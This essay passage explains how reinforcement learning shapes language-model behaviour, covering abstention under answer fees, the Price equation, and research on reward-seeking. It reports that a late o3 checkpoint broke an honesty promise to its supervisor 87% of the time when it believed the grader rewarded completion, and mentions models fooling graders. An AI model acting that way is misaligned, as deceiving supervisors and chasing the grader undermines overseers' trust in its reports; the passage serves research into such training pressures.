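With a fee of 0.5 on answers, a model that is right 40% of the time loses 0.7 on average by answering. An agent that understood this offer would decline to answer from the start, but training only gradually makes the model answer less often. As a simplification, suppose each training step multiplies the probability of a behavior by $e$ raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model answers 80% of the time at first, it answers 67% of the time after one step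 and 11% after five. A model that is right 90% of the time gains 0.3 on average by answering, so if it also starts at 80%, it answers 95% of the time after five steps.

Training therefore changes the weak model, whereas a screening contract would exclude it without making it more capable. The model might learn to abstain, as here, to answer correctly, or to write answers that fool the grader. The outcome depends on what the model can already do and what the grader rewards.

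Selection also acts only on responses the model produces. An agent can accept a contract for work it has never done, but a reward for abstaining has no effect on a model until it abstains. If the model abstains once in 10,000 responses, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight responses will include an abstention. A developer can get around this by first training the model on examples of abstention.

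In biology, the Price equation relates the change in a trait's average across a population to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation with GRPO, traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, closely matching the equation. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the covariance between a trait and reward, so a flat fee has no effect.

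The equation also shows how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. If a model's better answers also tend to be longer, training may make all its answers longer, whereas a person paid for right answers would have no reason to write more.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers mainly want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions, which can gain or lose influence through selection. On this view, a reward scheme strengthens some computations and weakens others, and none of them has to represent the scheme.

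### When behavior counts as a preference

Bergemann and colleagues' weaker interpretation is that a model has preferences if its choices are coherent. The example of the two models supports this view, because training eventually leads the weak model to abstain and the strong one to answer, as if each had compared the payoffs and chosen. A designer can therefore use economic theory to predict the behavior that training will produce, even if the model never considers the reward.

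The fitted rule for GPT-4o can also be read as a preference. When told to use a confidence threshold of 50%, the model answers when its confidence is above about 82%, as if a wrong answer were about 4.6 times as bad as a right one is good. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models they tested differ in how they implicitly weigh errors against unnecessary abstentions. GPT-4o's choices are coherent in one sense, because a single formula describes them fairly well across all the thresholds.

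But this description may apply only to the wording that produced it. After Moon's training on two thresholds, OLMo 3 abstained on about 99% of questions at 0.75, but it answered about 93% after a request for a short reply. The request didn't change the payoffs, so no single cost for wrong answers explains both results.

Coherent behavior can also fit several preferences. A model that abstains below 75% confidence might be following an instruction, repeating a habit from training, or trying to satisfy a grader. These explanations predict different behavior if the model comes to believe the grader rewards something else.

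### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this kind of test on OpenAI's o3. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognize a test. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and the company's leaders as preferring honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader matter relative to its beliefs about the leaders.

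In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise almost as often before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favor the grader's preferred coding style also grew during training, while its preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these results don't show how the released version of o3 behaves.

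In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's decisions were also the most inconsistent in Moon's tests.

The variety of the training tasks may be one reason for such differences. A trick that works in only one of 100 environments is reinforced in about 1% of training, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

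If that is right, broader training could produce models that behave more like the agents in contract theory, who change their behavior when the payment changes. A well-designed contract would then steer them more easily, but mistakes in the contract would also be more dangerous. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and usually broke it when it believed finishing the task would be rewarded.
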